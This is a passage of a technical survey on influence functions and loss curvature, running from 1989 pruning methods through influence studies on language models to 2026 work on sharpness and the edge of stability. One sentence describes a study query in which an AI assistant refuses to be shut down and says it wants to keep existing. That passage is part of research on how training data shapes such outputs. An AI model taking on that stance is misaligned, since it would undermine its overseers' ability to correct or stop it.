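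Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times per setting with different random starts. Neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect on the correlation. The largest eigenvalue rose with both, as Basu and colleagues had found, but the estimates did not get worse as it rose. Epifano and colleagues attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

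Their experiment differed slightly from that of Basu and colleagues. They computed influence for the last layer alone and retrained only that layer after each deletion. This may explain some of the difference in results, because fitting the last layer of a classifier to fixed features is a logistic regression, the case where influence functions work best. They also selected the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, whereas Basu and colleagues selected by influence.

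The two studies agree on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST. The correlation dropped sharply for larger convolutional networks, even with weight decay.

Epifano and colleagues doubted that these low correlations show a failure of influence functions, and they objected to two parts of how researchers test them. First, rank correlation ignores the size of effects. They showed one case where the estimated effects track the real ones closely and another where they clearly do not, both with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Basu and colleagues had preferred rank correlation because users mostly want examples in the right order, so this objection matters only to someone who needs the sizes. Epifano and colleagues also objected to continued training as a substitute for retraining.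 On Iris the test loss settled smoothly after a deletion, but on MNIST it fluctuated, which suggests that the network had left the minimum where the formula was computed.

They conclude that a flawed test gives no evidence against influence functions. Such a test can't support them either, and it is hard to rely on influence functions for large networks when nobody can check their accuracy there.

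### The damped formula and the proximal Bregman response

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) offered a different explanation for the failures. They argued that influence estimates on neural networks accurately measure something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. They studied a version that replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian and adds damping.

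In the two-weight network from earlier, the Hessian at the starting weights has rows (9, 4) and (4, 1) and eigenvalues 10.7 and −0.7. The Gauss-Newton Hessian that replaces it treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights, so it depends only on the slopes of the output, which are 3 and 1. Multiplying them pairwise gives rows (9, 3) and (3, 1), with eigenvalues 10 and 0. The two matrices differ by the error, here 1, times the curvature of the output, so they are equal when the model fits perfectly.

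For losses that are convex in the network's output, such as squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers and language models), the Gauss-Newton Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Damping by a positive constant λ makes every eigenvalue at least λ, so the inverse exists. In a direction with curvature c, the damped formula divides the push by c + λ instead of c. This has little effect in sharply curved directions but prevents enormous changes in flat ones. Damping is mathematically equivalent to adding a penalty for moving the weights away from their old values.

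Bae and colleagues started from leave-one-out retraining and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the influence formula, measuring how far the network's outputs moved at each step:

- They continued training from the finished weights instead of starting again from the initial ones. In the two-weight network all weights with a product of 2 fit equally well, so a new start can end at a different point of the valley for reasons unrelated to the deleted example.
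- They added the penalty for moving away from the finished weights, which corresponds to damping.
- They replaced the training loss with one that the finished weights already minimise. A network that has not converged will improve on all its examples if training goes on, and much of what retraining measures is this extra training.
- They replaced the network with its linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one.
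- They solved the resulting equations approximately, as in practice.

The first three changes accounted for most of the mismatch in every task, including training a small transformer on newspaper text. For the transformer, the largest part came from training that had not converged. The errors from the last two changes were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

After the first three changes, the quantity left is the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of weights θ that minimises

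(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the finished weights, f is the network's output and ε = 1/n. D, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the new outputs are from the old ones, and for squared error it is simply half the squared difference. In words, it is how the trained network would change if one pushed it to do worse on z while holding its other predictions and its weights close to where they are. Retraining without z has no such restraint.

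Bae and colleagues then deleted random training examples from MNIST and correlated the influence estimates with each version of the true change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
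| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each experiment used 20 deletions, so a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 cannot be distinguished from zero by the usual standard. Random examples also have tiny effects that training noise can easily hide, whereas Koh and Liang had picked the most influential ones. The first two columns are therefore weak evidence that influence functions fail at retraining in general. The correlations in the last column are much harder to explain by chance, though some rank correlations with the proximal Bregman response were lower, down to 0.52 for LeNet.

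Whether this justifies using influence functions depends on their purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that finding influential or mislabelled examples never required exact retraining, and that the effect of extra training is a nuisance anyway. But they designed their new target to fit the influence-function formula, so agreement between the two mainly shows that the calculation is sound. Someone who wants to know whether a model would have learned something without a given document still needs to know what retraining without it would produce.

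The study also found that more damping made the formula's linear approximation more accurate but moved its target further from retraining. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error. In contrast to Basu and colleagues, the study found no strong relationship with depth.

### Language models up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had computed influence functions for were image transformers with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, raised this to 52 billion by calculating the inverse differently. The iterative methods start again for every query (a prompt and completion whose sources the researchers want to find) and may need thousands of steps each time. The study used an approximation called EK-FAC, which does the heavy computation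 only once.

EK-FAC uses the fact that, for a single token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the outer product of two vectors, the activations coming into the layer and the gradient at its outputs. Its predecessor, K-FAC, assumes that these two vectors are independent and that different layers do not interact. Each layer's curvature matrix then factors into two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, and inverting these gives the inverse of the full matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a curvature matrix of 10¹² entries, but the two factors together have only two million. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of K-FAC's approximation and re-estimates the eigenvalues, which makes the approximation more accurate.

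The team checked the estimates against the proximal Bregman response for small networks and for a language model of 810 million parameters. The EK-FAC estimates matched this response about as well as those from the slower iterative method did, and better than a product of gradients with no curvature correction. The team did not check the larger models this way, and they left open how well the proximal Bregman response captures what people want to know about training. They calculated influence only for the feedforward layers.

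The other large computation was the gradients of the training texts. One way to reduce it was to search only texts that shared words with the query, but this favoured the kind of match the researchers wanted to test. They therefore also processed dozens of queries together and scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens, still a fraction of the training data.

The most influential training texts changed with the size of the model. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it wants to go on existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query, and one was a passage about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a crew prepares to leave the ship's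 computer behind. It shares the query's theme but few of its words. Larger models also showed more influence across languages.

Influence was concentrated, but no single text dominated. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a text would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. In the eight queries whose distributions the study plots, no sequence reached 1 and values above 0.1 were rare, so the completions seem to draw on a great many texts. The team did find the copying it expected for famous quotations, where the top results contained the quotation itself.

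The researchers also found that word order matters a great deal. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential texts mentioned the office before the name, and those with the opposite order had almost no influence. Later in 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported independent evidence that suggests this was not just a quirk of the method. They found that language models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot complete "B is A".

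Other observations are less secure. Texts whose influence came from just a few tokens often looked unrelated to the query. The researchers marked these texts as spurious and mostly showed others, but they say they do not know whether such texts reflect an error in the algorithm or a real pattern. The examples that readers find most persuasive were therefore chosen partly because they looked sensible.

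### Retraining tests on language models, 2026

Even when influence estimates agree with the proximal Bregman response and the top-ranked texts look plausible, a language model may not have learned from those texts. Leave-one-out retraining can hardly settle the question, because the effect of removing one example is too small to measure. As Epifano and colleagues point out, one example carries a weight of 1/150 on Iris but roughly 1/60,000 on MNIST, and a single sentence's share of a language model's training data is far smaller. Removing many sentences together has a large enough effect.

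*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* studied models of about 67 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, the researchers scored every training sentence by how much it supported the model's preference for correct sentences over slightly altered, incorrect ones. They set aside the sentences that contained the phenomenon itself and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring of the rest, about 2.5% of the text. Then they retrained the model from the same starting weights, with the same data order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

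Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy further for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that only shared vocabulary with the test sentences lowered accuracy less. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other phenomenon by only 0.3.

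This test is more demanding than checking agreement with the proximal Bregman response, because it uses retraining from scratch. It supports the modest claim that adding up individual scores identifies a group of sentences that matters much more than a random group. The study did not test whether the scores predict the size of a group's effect, and masking could still hide sentences that matter only together. Some of the largest drops came in phenomena that the models had barely learned, such as one kind of question on which the full model scored 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

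The choice of quantity to trace can also introduce error. Most studies trace the loss on the query, but a query contains much besides the trait of interest. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that loss-based influence tends to return texts related to generic concepts in the query. Replacing the loss with a measure of the concept itself recovered the target trait more directly. The derivation allows this substitution without any other change.

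Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test using pairs of models, one trained with the sentences that had a target property and one trained without them. They tested four grammatical properties, such as reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") and words like "any" that usually need a negation. A separate set of experiments used facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. The models used the GPT-2 design and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers kept only the queries that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong. The excluded sentences had made a difference on these queries, so a working influence function should rank them highly.

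Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy more on grammar than on facts. At 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words like "any" dropped from 86% to 54%. On facts with enough support in Wikipedia, it fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, even though the researchers had removed sentences that mentioned both entities and many that mentioned just one. Only 261 facts met this support condition for the Wikipedia model. A model can evidently learn or guess some of these facts from other text.

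Of their three approximations, GradSim leaves out the curvature, TrackStar estimates it from the gradients of training texts and queries, and K-FAC uses the two-factor method described above. The baseline was BM25, a standard text-search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. Each method ranked training sentences by how much higher they scored for the correct version of a test sentence than for the incorrect one, and the researchers counted how many of the top ten had the target property.

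At best, 86% of the top ten had the property for sentences like "There are few cars", 51% for words like "any" and for a rule about the word order of questions, and 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts, the best result was 35% on one body of text and 26% on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties and TrackStar did best on facts. GradSim was consistently the weakest, which fits what Koh and Liang had seen with ones and sevens.

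All of the top ten results from BM25 text search were correct for reflexive pronouns. BM25 also matched the best influence method on the question rule, but did worse on the other two grammatical properties. It did worse on facts too, but that comparison was unfair to it because subtracting the scores of two test sentences that differ only in the answer, such as France or Germany, leaves a search for that single word. Ranking by the correct sentence alone substantially improved BM25's results on facts, and in two earlier studies that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, BM25 had beaten influence methods at finding texts that state a fact.

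That simpler ranking is also more realistic, because a user who wants to explain an answer rarely has a matching wrong answer to subtract. It worked almost as well as the contrast in three of the settings, but not for reflexive pronouns or words like "any".

A low score in this test need not mean that an influence function failed. Many of the other top sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". The Wikipedia experiment suggests that models learn grammar from such sentences. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 indirectly related sentences did more harm than removing 60,000 that contained the phenomenon. However, Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the indirect sentences that their methods had found, so they cannot tell whether those sentences were useful evidence or coincidental matches.

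In the facts experiment, some of the top results were clearly artifacts of the procedure. On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. In another count, 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to rescaling all gradients to equal length, which gives a single mention in a very short text as much weight as a whole paragraph.

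They trained each model once, with one design, and searched samples of five million sentences when calculating influence. They warn against using the scores to pay authors for contributing to a model's answers or to decide which data to delete, because an error could mean rewarding or blaming the wrong text.

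## Curvature, from pruning small networks to sharpness in language models (1989 to 2026)

Curvature analysis of neural networks began as a way to predict the result of an ablation without carrying it out. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted to remove weights from trained networks, because a network with too many weights for its training data does badly on new examples. They could have found which weights to remove by setting each one to zero in turn and measuring the error again, but they considered this far too laborious even for a network of about 2,600 weights. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989) instead used second derivatives to calculate how much removing each weight would change the error.

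### Predicting the cost of removing a weight

If each weight i changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss changes by

Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms

where gᵢ is the slope for weight i, hᵢᵢ is its curvature, and the third sum runs over pairs of different weights. Le Cun and his colleagues made three simplifications. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, so every gᵢ is zero. They ignored the cross terms hᵢⱼ, which amounts to assuming that the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of the costs of deleting each one. They also treated the loss as quadratic, which removes the higher-order terms. Deleting a weight w means changing it by −w, so the predicted cost is ½hw². They called this the weight's saliency.

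The usual practice was to delete the smallest weights, and the formula shows how this can go wrong. Removing a weight of 0.5 with curvature 8 increases the loss by ½ × 8 × 0.5² = 1.0, five times the increase from removing a weight of 2 with curvature 0.1, which is ½ × 0.1 × 2² = 0.2.

Computing the diagonal curvatures hᵢᵢ takes about as much work as computing one gradient, because both use a similar backward pass. Le Cun and his colleagues tried the method on a network with 2,578 free parameters that read handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. Deleting them at random raised it too much to fit on the same plot. The predicted error matched the measured error until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. Beyond that the prediction was too low, which they attributed to the neglected cross terms and to the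 larger weights, for which the quadratic approximation is worse. With retraining, the network performed almost as well as before after losing 1,500 parameters.

They also used saliency to study a network's design. On an older digit network with 10,000 parameters, charts of the saliencies showed that several large groups of weights were expendable, and they removed the second-to-last layer. The squared error on the training set rose tenfold, but the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits than before.

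Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the cross terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, sets one weight to zero and changes all the others to compensate, choosing the changes that raise the quadratic loss least. The minimum has a closed form. Removing weight q costs

w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

and the best adjustment of all the weights is −w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq times column q of the inverse Hessian. If the Hessian has no cross terms, [H⁻¹]_qq is just 1/h_qq and the cost is again ½hw².

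The difference shows up with just three weights, a, b and c, all equal to 1. The weights a and b each have curvature 1, with a cross term of 0.9 between them because they act on nearly identical inputs, and c has curvature 0.5 and no cross terms. Optimal Brain Damage estimates that deleting a or b would raise the loss by 0.5 and deleting c would raise it by 0.25, so it deletes c. Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates an increase of only 0.095 for a, because adjusting b can compensate for most of the effect, so it deletes a and raises b to 1.9. Cross terms also make the sum of saliencies inaccurate when many weights are deleted. Deleting both a and b raises the loss by 1.9, while their Optimal Brain Damage saliencies add up to only 1.0. Redundant attention heads cause the same underestimate when an experimenter removes them one at a time. Optimal Brain Surgeon avoids it here because it recalculates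 the saliencies of the remaining weights after each deletion.

Hassibi and Stork used the Gauss-Newton Hessian and built its inverse directly from the gradients of the network's outputs, one training example at a time. Every Hessian they examined had large cross terms. They tested their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. On the network they plotted, pruning by size, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each removed a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still compute XOR, and retraining could not restore that ability in the other two. On three benchmarks built from logical rules, their method matched the accuracy of the best known networks with 14 weights instead of 58, 15 instead of 39, and 4 instead of 39. It also cut their version of NETtalk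 from 5,546 weights to 1,560 while lowering its test error.

They remarked that one could fix a weight at some constant instead of zero, as optimal ablation now does with whole components.

### The same formula in language models

The method needed the Hessian, which was too large to store for a model with billions of weights. By 2022 the reason for pruning had also changed. Developers wanted to fit large models into memory, and a model the size of GPT-3 takes up 326 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Quantisation can shrink such a model by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values, so that it needs fewer bits. Pruning is the special case in which the allowed value is zero.

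*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) made the Hessian manageable by changing the loss. The researchers ran a small sample of text through the model and recorded the inputs X to one layer with weight matrix W. They then looked for rounded weights Ŵ that minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared change in the layer's output. Because the output is linear in the weights, this error is exactly quadratic, and its Hessian for one row of weights is 2XXᵀ.

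With this substitution, the approximations of 1989 are no longer needed. The original weights give an error of zero, so they are a true minimum even if the model has not converged, and there are no higher-order terms to drop. The Hessian is also small enough to keep its cross terms, since a layer with 10,000 inputs needs only 10⁸ entries, and all the rows share one Hessian because it depends only on the inputs. However, a layer's output error is not the loss of the language model. Small errors in every layer are not guaranteed to leave the predictions intact, so researchers have to compress the model and test it.

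An earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, had already put rounding into Hassibi and Stork's formula. It replaced w_q with the rounding error, rounded the weight that would raise the loss least, adjusted the rest and repeated. It took about an hour on an image network of 25 million weights and was far too slow for billions. Frantar and colleagues found that the order hardly mattered. Rounding the easiest weights first leaves the hardest ones until the end, when few unrounded weights remain to compensate for them. They therefore rounded every row in the same fixed order, which requires one update of the inverse Hessian per column instead of one per weight. A layer with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns then needs 10,000 updates instead of 100 million. GPTQ no longer ranks the weights, which was the whole purpose of Optimal Brain Damage, but it keeps the compensation that Hassibi and Stork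 added.

Large models also caused a failure that small networks had not shown. Repeated updates accumulated numerical errors until the computed inverse was no longer positive definite, and the method then adjusted the remaining weights in the wrong directions. In models above a few billion weights, this almost certainly happened in at least a few layers. Frantar and colleagues added damping of 1% of the average diagonal entry and calculated the needed parts of the inverse in advance with a Cholesky decomposition, a more stable way of factoring a matrix. Their method compressed models of about 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four hours on one graphics processor, with little loss of accuracy. Earlier methods that did not retrain the model had stayed accurate only at 8 bits.

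*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) used the same layer-by-layer loss to delete weights. The ranking matters again here, because the method has to choose which weights to delete. It does this in blocks of 128 columns, using Hassibi and Stork's formula for how much each deletion raises the loss. It removed 50 to 60% of the 175 billion weights in OPT-175B, an open model, with minor loss of accuracy and no retraining. Deleting the smallest weights instead preserved accuracy only up to 10% and ruined the model beyond 30%. Le Cun and his colleagues' objection to pruning by size, which they raised for a network of 2,578 parameters, therefore also holds for a transformer almost 70 million times larger.

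Frantar and Alistarh also found that larger models lose less accuracy when the same share of weights is removed. The Pythia experiments of Gupta and colleagues seem to show the opposite, since larger models repaired less of the damage to a few heads. But Gupta and colleagues removed selected heads and measured performance on one task, whereas Frantar and Alistarh, with SparseGPT, removed weights from every layer and measured prediction on general text.

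Researchers still build on this line of work. *GPTVQ* (2024) extends GPTQ to vector quantisation, which rounds small groups of weights together. When GPTQ compresses the earlier layers of a model, later layers receive slightly different inputs from before. *GPTAQ* (2025) addresses this mismatch while keeping the inverse-Hessian update, and reports results on LLaMA3-8B, an open language model. *Dissecting Bit-Level Scaling Laws in Quantizing Vision Generative Models* (2025) applies GPTQ to models that generate images. It traces the method back to Optimal Brain Surgeon, which it wrongly credits to LeCun.

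### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

Le Cun and his colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect smaller networks to generalise well to new data. A network that takes few bits to describe has probably captured the regularities in its training data and left out the noise. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied this idea to the shape of the loss minimum. In a flat minimum, the weights can shift a good deal before the loss rises, so they can be described with fewer digits than in a sharp one. Their algorithm searched for flat regions, and they reported that it beat Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon at predicting stock prices.

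The idea returned to prominence twenty years later because of a problem with large-batch training. Training on large batches of examples is faster on parallel hardware, but the resulting networks often did worse on new data. Nitish Keskar and colleagues (2017) compared batches of 256 examples with batches of a tenth of the training set on six image and speech networks. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but the large-batch networks scored up to five points lower on test accuracy. They also sat in sharper minima, measured by how far the loss could rise within a small box around the weights. The team proposed that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima.

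In the same year, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that sharpness can differ between networks that compute the same function. In a model with two weights and loss ½(ab − 1)², only the product ab affects the output, so a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function and must generalise equally well. At any point where ab = 1, the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), and its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The sharpness is therefore 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. The same rescaling works in real networks that use ReLU, a common nonlinear function that passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights going into a ReLU unit by any positive number and dividing those coming out by the same number leaves every output unchanged, so a flat minimum can be made arbitrarily sharp this way.

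This rules out sharpness as a cause of good generalisation in its own right. Keskar's result could still stand as a correlation, because training might rarely reach the lopsided solutions in Dinh's argument. In 2021 Jungmin Kwon and colleagues tried to repair the measure with adaptive sharpness, which allows each weight to move in proportion to its size. In the example, this multiplies the Hessian's entries by the sizes of the weights involved, so at both points the scaled Hessian has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and the sharpness is 2.

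Measures based on sharpness predicted generalisation well at first. In 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with varied settings and compared over 40 candidate predictors, and those based on sharpness were among the best. Minimising sharpness during training also often improved test accuracy.

Adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation on newer models. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested several versions of it, mostly on transformers, from image classifiers trained from scratch to a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In several cases the sharper solutions did better on data that differed from the training set. Simran Kaur, Jeremy Cohen and Zachary Lipton had meanwhile found that changing the batch size together with the learning rate, which scales each gradient step, could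 alter the largest eigenvalue without affecting generalisation. The rescaling objection cannot explain the failures on transformers, because adaptive sharpness was designed to answer it.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate. A high learning rate helps generalisation in some setups and hurts it in others, so sharpness could look like a good or bad sign depending on the experiment.

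### Why the learning rate limits sharpness

The learning rate limits the curvature at which gradient descent is stable. On a one-dimensional bowl with loss ½λx², where λ is the curvature, the slope is λx, so a step with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηλ)x. If ηλ is between 0 and 2, x shrinks towards the minimum. Above 2, the multiplier is below −1, so each step takes x to the other side of the minimum and further out. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is a curvature of 20. At a curvature of 18 each step multiplies x by −0.8, and at 22 by −1.2, which takes x more than six times as far out after ten steps. In a bowl with many dimensions, the steepest direction becomes unstable first, so the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, has to stay below 2/η.

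When a loss isn't quadratic, training can recover even if the sharpness starts above the stability limit of 2 divided by the learning rate. The loss ½(ab − 1)² is a simple example. With a learning rate of 0.03, the limit is about 67, and at a = 10 and b = 0.11 the sharpness is about 100. If gradient descent starts there, the error ab − 1 roughly doubles and changes sign at nearly every step, and the loss climbs from 0.005 to more than 460 within nine steps. The loss then collapses, and the weights settle near a = 2.5 and b = 0.4, where the sharpness is only about 6. This happens because the slope for a is the error times b. As b swings up and down, it tends to have the same sign as the error, so their product is positive on average and the updates reduce a. The curvature in the direction of b is a², so the swings in b die out as a falls. Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues described this behavior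 in neural networks in 2020 and called it a catapult.

The two points in Dinh's example compute the same function, but gradient descent with this learning rate can stay at only one of them. Sharpness provides a great deal of information about which weights a given training procedure can reach, but little about the function the network has learned.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that neural networks usually train at this limit. They ran gradient descent on the full training set with a fixed learning rate η and tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. It rose steadily, which they called progressive sharpening, until it reached 2/η, and then hovered there. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer stretches. They called this the edge of stability and found it across network designs, datasets and loss functions. Classical theory guarantees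 that the loss falls at every step only while the sharpness is below 2/η, so much of that theory does not cover how networks train in practice.

### Explanations of the edge of stability

Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained in 2023 why training does not diverge at the edge. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the weights oscillate along the steepest direction. The third-order terms of the loss, which a quadratic approximation drops, turn this oscillation into a slow drift towards lower sharpness, as happened to a in the example. When the sharpness falls back below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, sharpening resumes, and the cycle repeats. Their account does not explain why training reaches the edge.

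Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers an argument for that based on adding up the changes in loss. When gradient descent takes a step d, the loss changes by exactly

−½‖d‖² (2/η − r)

where r is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. Summed over a whole run, the changes add up to the total fall in loss, which cannot be larger than the starting loss if the loss is never negative. If the weights keep moving, the sum of the squared steps grows without limit, so the average of 2/η − r, weighted by squared step length, has to shrink towards zero. With η = 0.5 the limit is 4. If the loss starts at 1 and the squared steps add up to 100, the average curvature along the path is at least 3.98.

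The result holds for any smooth loss that has a lower bound, but its generality limits what it can show. If the squared steps in this example add up to only 0.5, the average need not exceed 0, and the curvature need not rise. A run that converges quickly can therefore finish far below the edge. The argument shows where the curvature must go if a network keeps moving, but a full explanation would also show why networks keep moving. Litman checked the results on small networks, including a three-layer image classifier.

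*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) studied training before it reaches the edge. Lee and Lee trained the same small image classifier with ten optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into steps), at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1, for 200,000 steps each. Many optimisers use momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one. The usual form with momentum β eventually moves the weights 1/(1 − β) times as far for a given gradient. Once Lee and Lee scaled the learning rates to allow for this, the sharpness curves of all ten optimisers nearly coincided until each reached its own edge. A convolutional network and a small vision transformer each had a differently shaped curve, again almost independent of the optimiser.

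This suggests that progressive sharpening comes from the network and its data, while the optimiser determines where it stops. Lee and Lee also found that at low learning rates the sharpness ended below its starting value, so sharpening is not universal. They left out optimisers that scale the step for each weight separately, such as Adam. This is a serious gap for research on language models, because most of their developers use Adam.

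The original measurement also fails when training uses small random batches, as nearly all practical training does, because the sharpness of the full loss can then level off far below 2/η. In 2024, Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano proposed using batch sharpness instead, which measures the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient and averages over batches. Without momentum, batch sharpness settles at 2/η. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues found that momentum raises this level to 2(1 + β)/η with large batches and lowers it to 2(1 − β)/η with small ones. For a learning rate of 0.005 and β = 0.9, these levels are 760 and 40, compared with 400 without momentum.

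To test whether training had reached a stability limit or merely levelled off, Andreyev and colleagues restarted runs from saved weights with a slightly higher learning rate, a smaller batch or (with small batches) more momentum. The loss spiked and the curvature then settled at a new level, as expected at a stability limit. Their experiments covered fairly simple image tasks, and they have not proved that batch sharpness governs stability when training uses momentum.

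Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) returned to the question of generalisation in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, which examined how the edge affects learning. They trained a network to tell cars from trucks until its sharpness reached the limit, then continued training two copies. One kept the same learning rate, and the other halved it, which doubled the limit and took that copy off the edge. The copy at the edge learned outliers faster, both images far from their class average and mislabelled images, while the other copy learned typical and borderline images faster.

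The effect depends on whether a group of examples pulls the weights along the steepest direction. Kwag and colleagues had made the unusual images by pushing ordinary ones away from the other class along one common line. When they pushed each image the same distance in a random direction instead, the advantage mostly disappeared. The advantage also depended on the loss. Under cross-entropy, the gradient for an image fades once the network classifies it confidently, and only the wrongly labelled images still benefited. They conclude that low curvature helps or harms depending on which examples dominate the steepest direction, which might explain why studies of flatness and generalisation disagree. The evidence for that explanation is preliminary. The trade-off appeared in other designs but weakened as the number of classes grew, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

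### Critical sharpness and OLMo-2

Most studies of sharpness have used networks of around 10 million parameters. Pearlmutter's Hessian-vector products need second derivatives, which the fast attention routines used to train language models usually do not provide. Finding the Hessian's largest eigenvalue can also take hundreds of these products and may fail to converge.

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, avoid second derivatives by inferring sharpness from the stability limit. They find the smallest learning rate η_c at which the optimiser's next step would raise the loss, and define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c. To find η_c, they double or halve a trial learning rate until they have one value that lowers the loss and one that raises it, then repeatedly halve the interval between them.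 Each trial requires only a forward pass to compute the loss. Five or six trials are usually enough, because the previous measurement gives a good first guess.

In the two-weight network with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3 and a target of 2, the gradient is (3, 1) and the sharpness is 10.7. A gradient descent step returns the loss to its starting value at a learning rate of 0.214, so the critical sharpness is 9.4. This is lower than 10.7 partly because the gradient does not point exactly along the direction of highest curvature, so the curvature along the step is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, here 10.6. The rest of the gap arises because the loss is not quadratic over a step of that length.

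On a small image classifier trained with full batches, the largest eigenvalue rose from the start, while the critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to the limit. With smaller batches, both rose gradually. Kalra and colleagues then trained transformers of about 100 million parameters on web text with a version of Adam. Adam gives each weight its own step size, so the relevant eigenvalue is that of the Hessian rescaled to account for those step sizes. The critical sharpness followed this eigenvalue well. Both fell as the learning rate warmed up, levelled off while it was constant and rose as it decreased, although the critical sharpness stayed somewhat below the theoretical limit.

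The larger model was OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. Critical sharpness was measured at each snapshot without changing the weights. It dropped quickly at first, then rose throughout the rest of pre-training, which covered 4 trillion tokens, and through a later stage of 50 billion tokens on selected text. Earlier work on small networks predicts this pattern, because OLMo-2's learning rate falls after its warm-up, which raises the stability limit.

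Kalra and colleagues claim in their abstract to show progressive sharpening and the edge of stability at up to 7 billion parameters, but their evidence for the edge of stability goes no further than the 100-million-parameter models. For OLMo-2 they show only progressive sharpening. They measured sharpness with batches about 60 times smaller than those used in training. They acknowledge that this moves the stability limit, so they could not tell whether the model was at that limit. They also lacked the developers' optimiser state, so they rebuilt it by running 100 steps of Adam's averaging on frozen weights, then averaged their measurements over the next 100 steps. The upward trend probably holds despite both approximations, but the exact values mean little.

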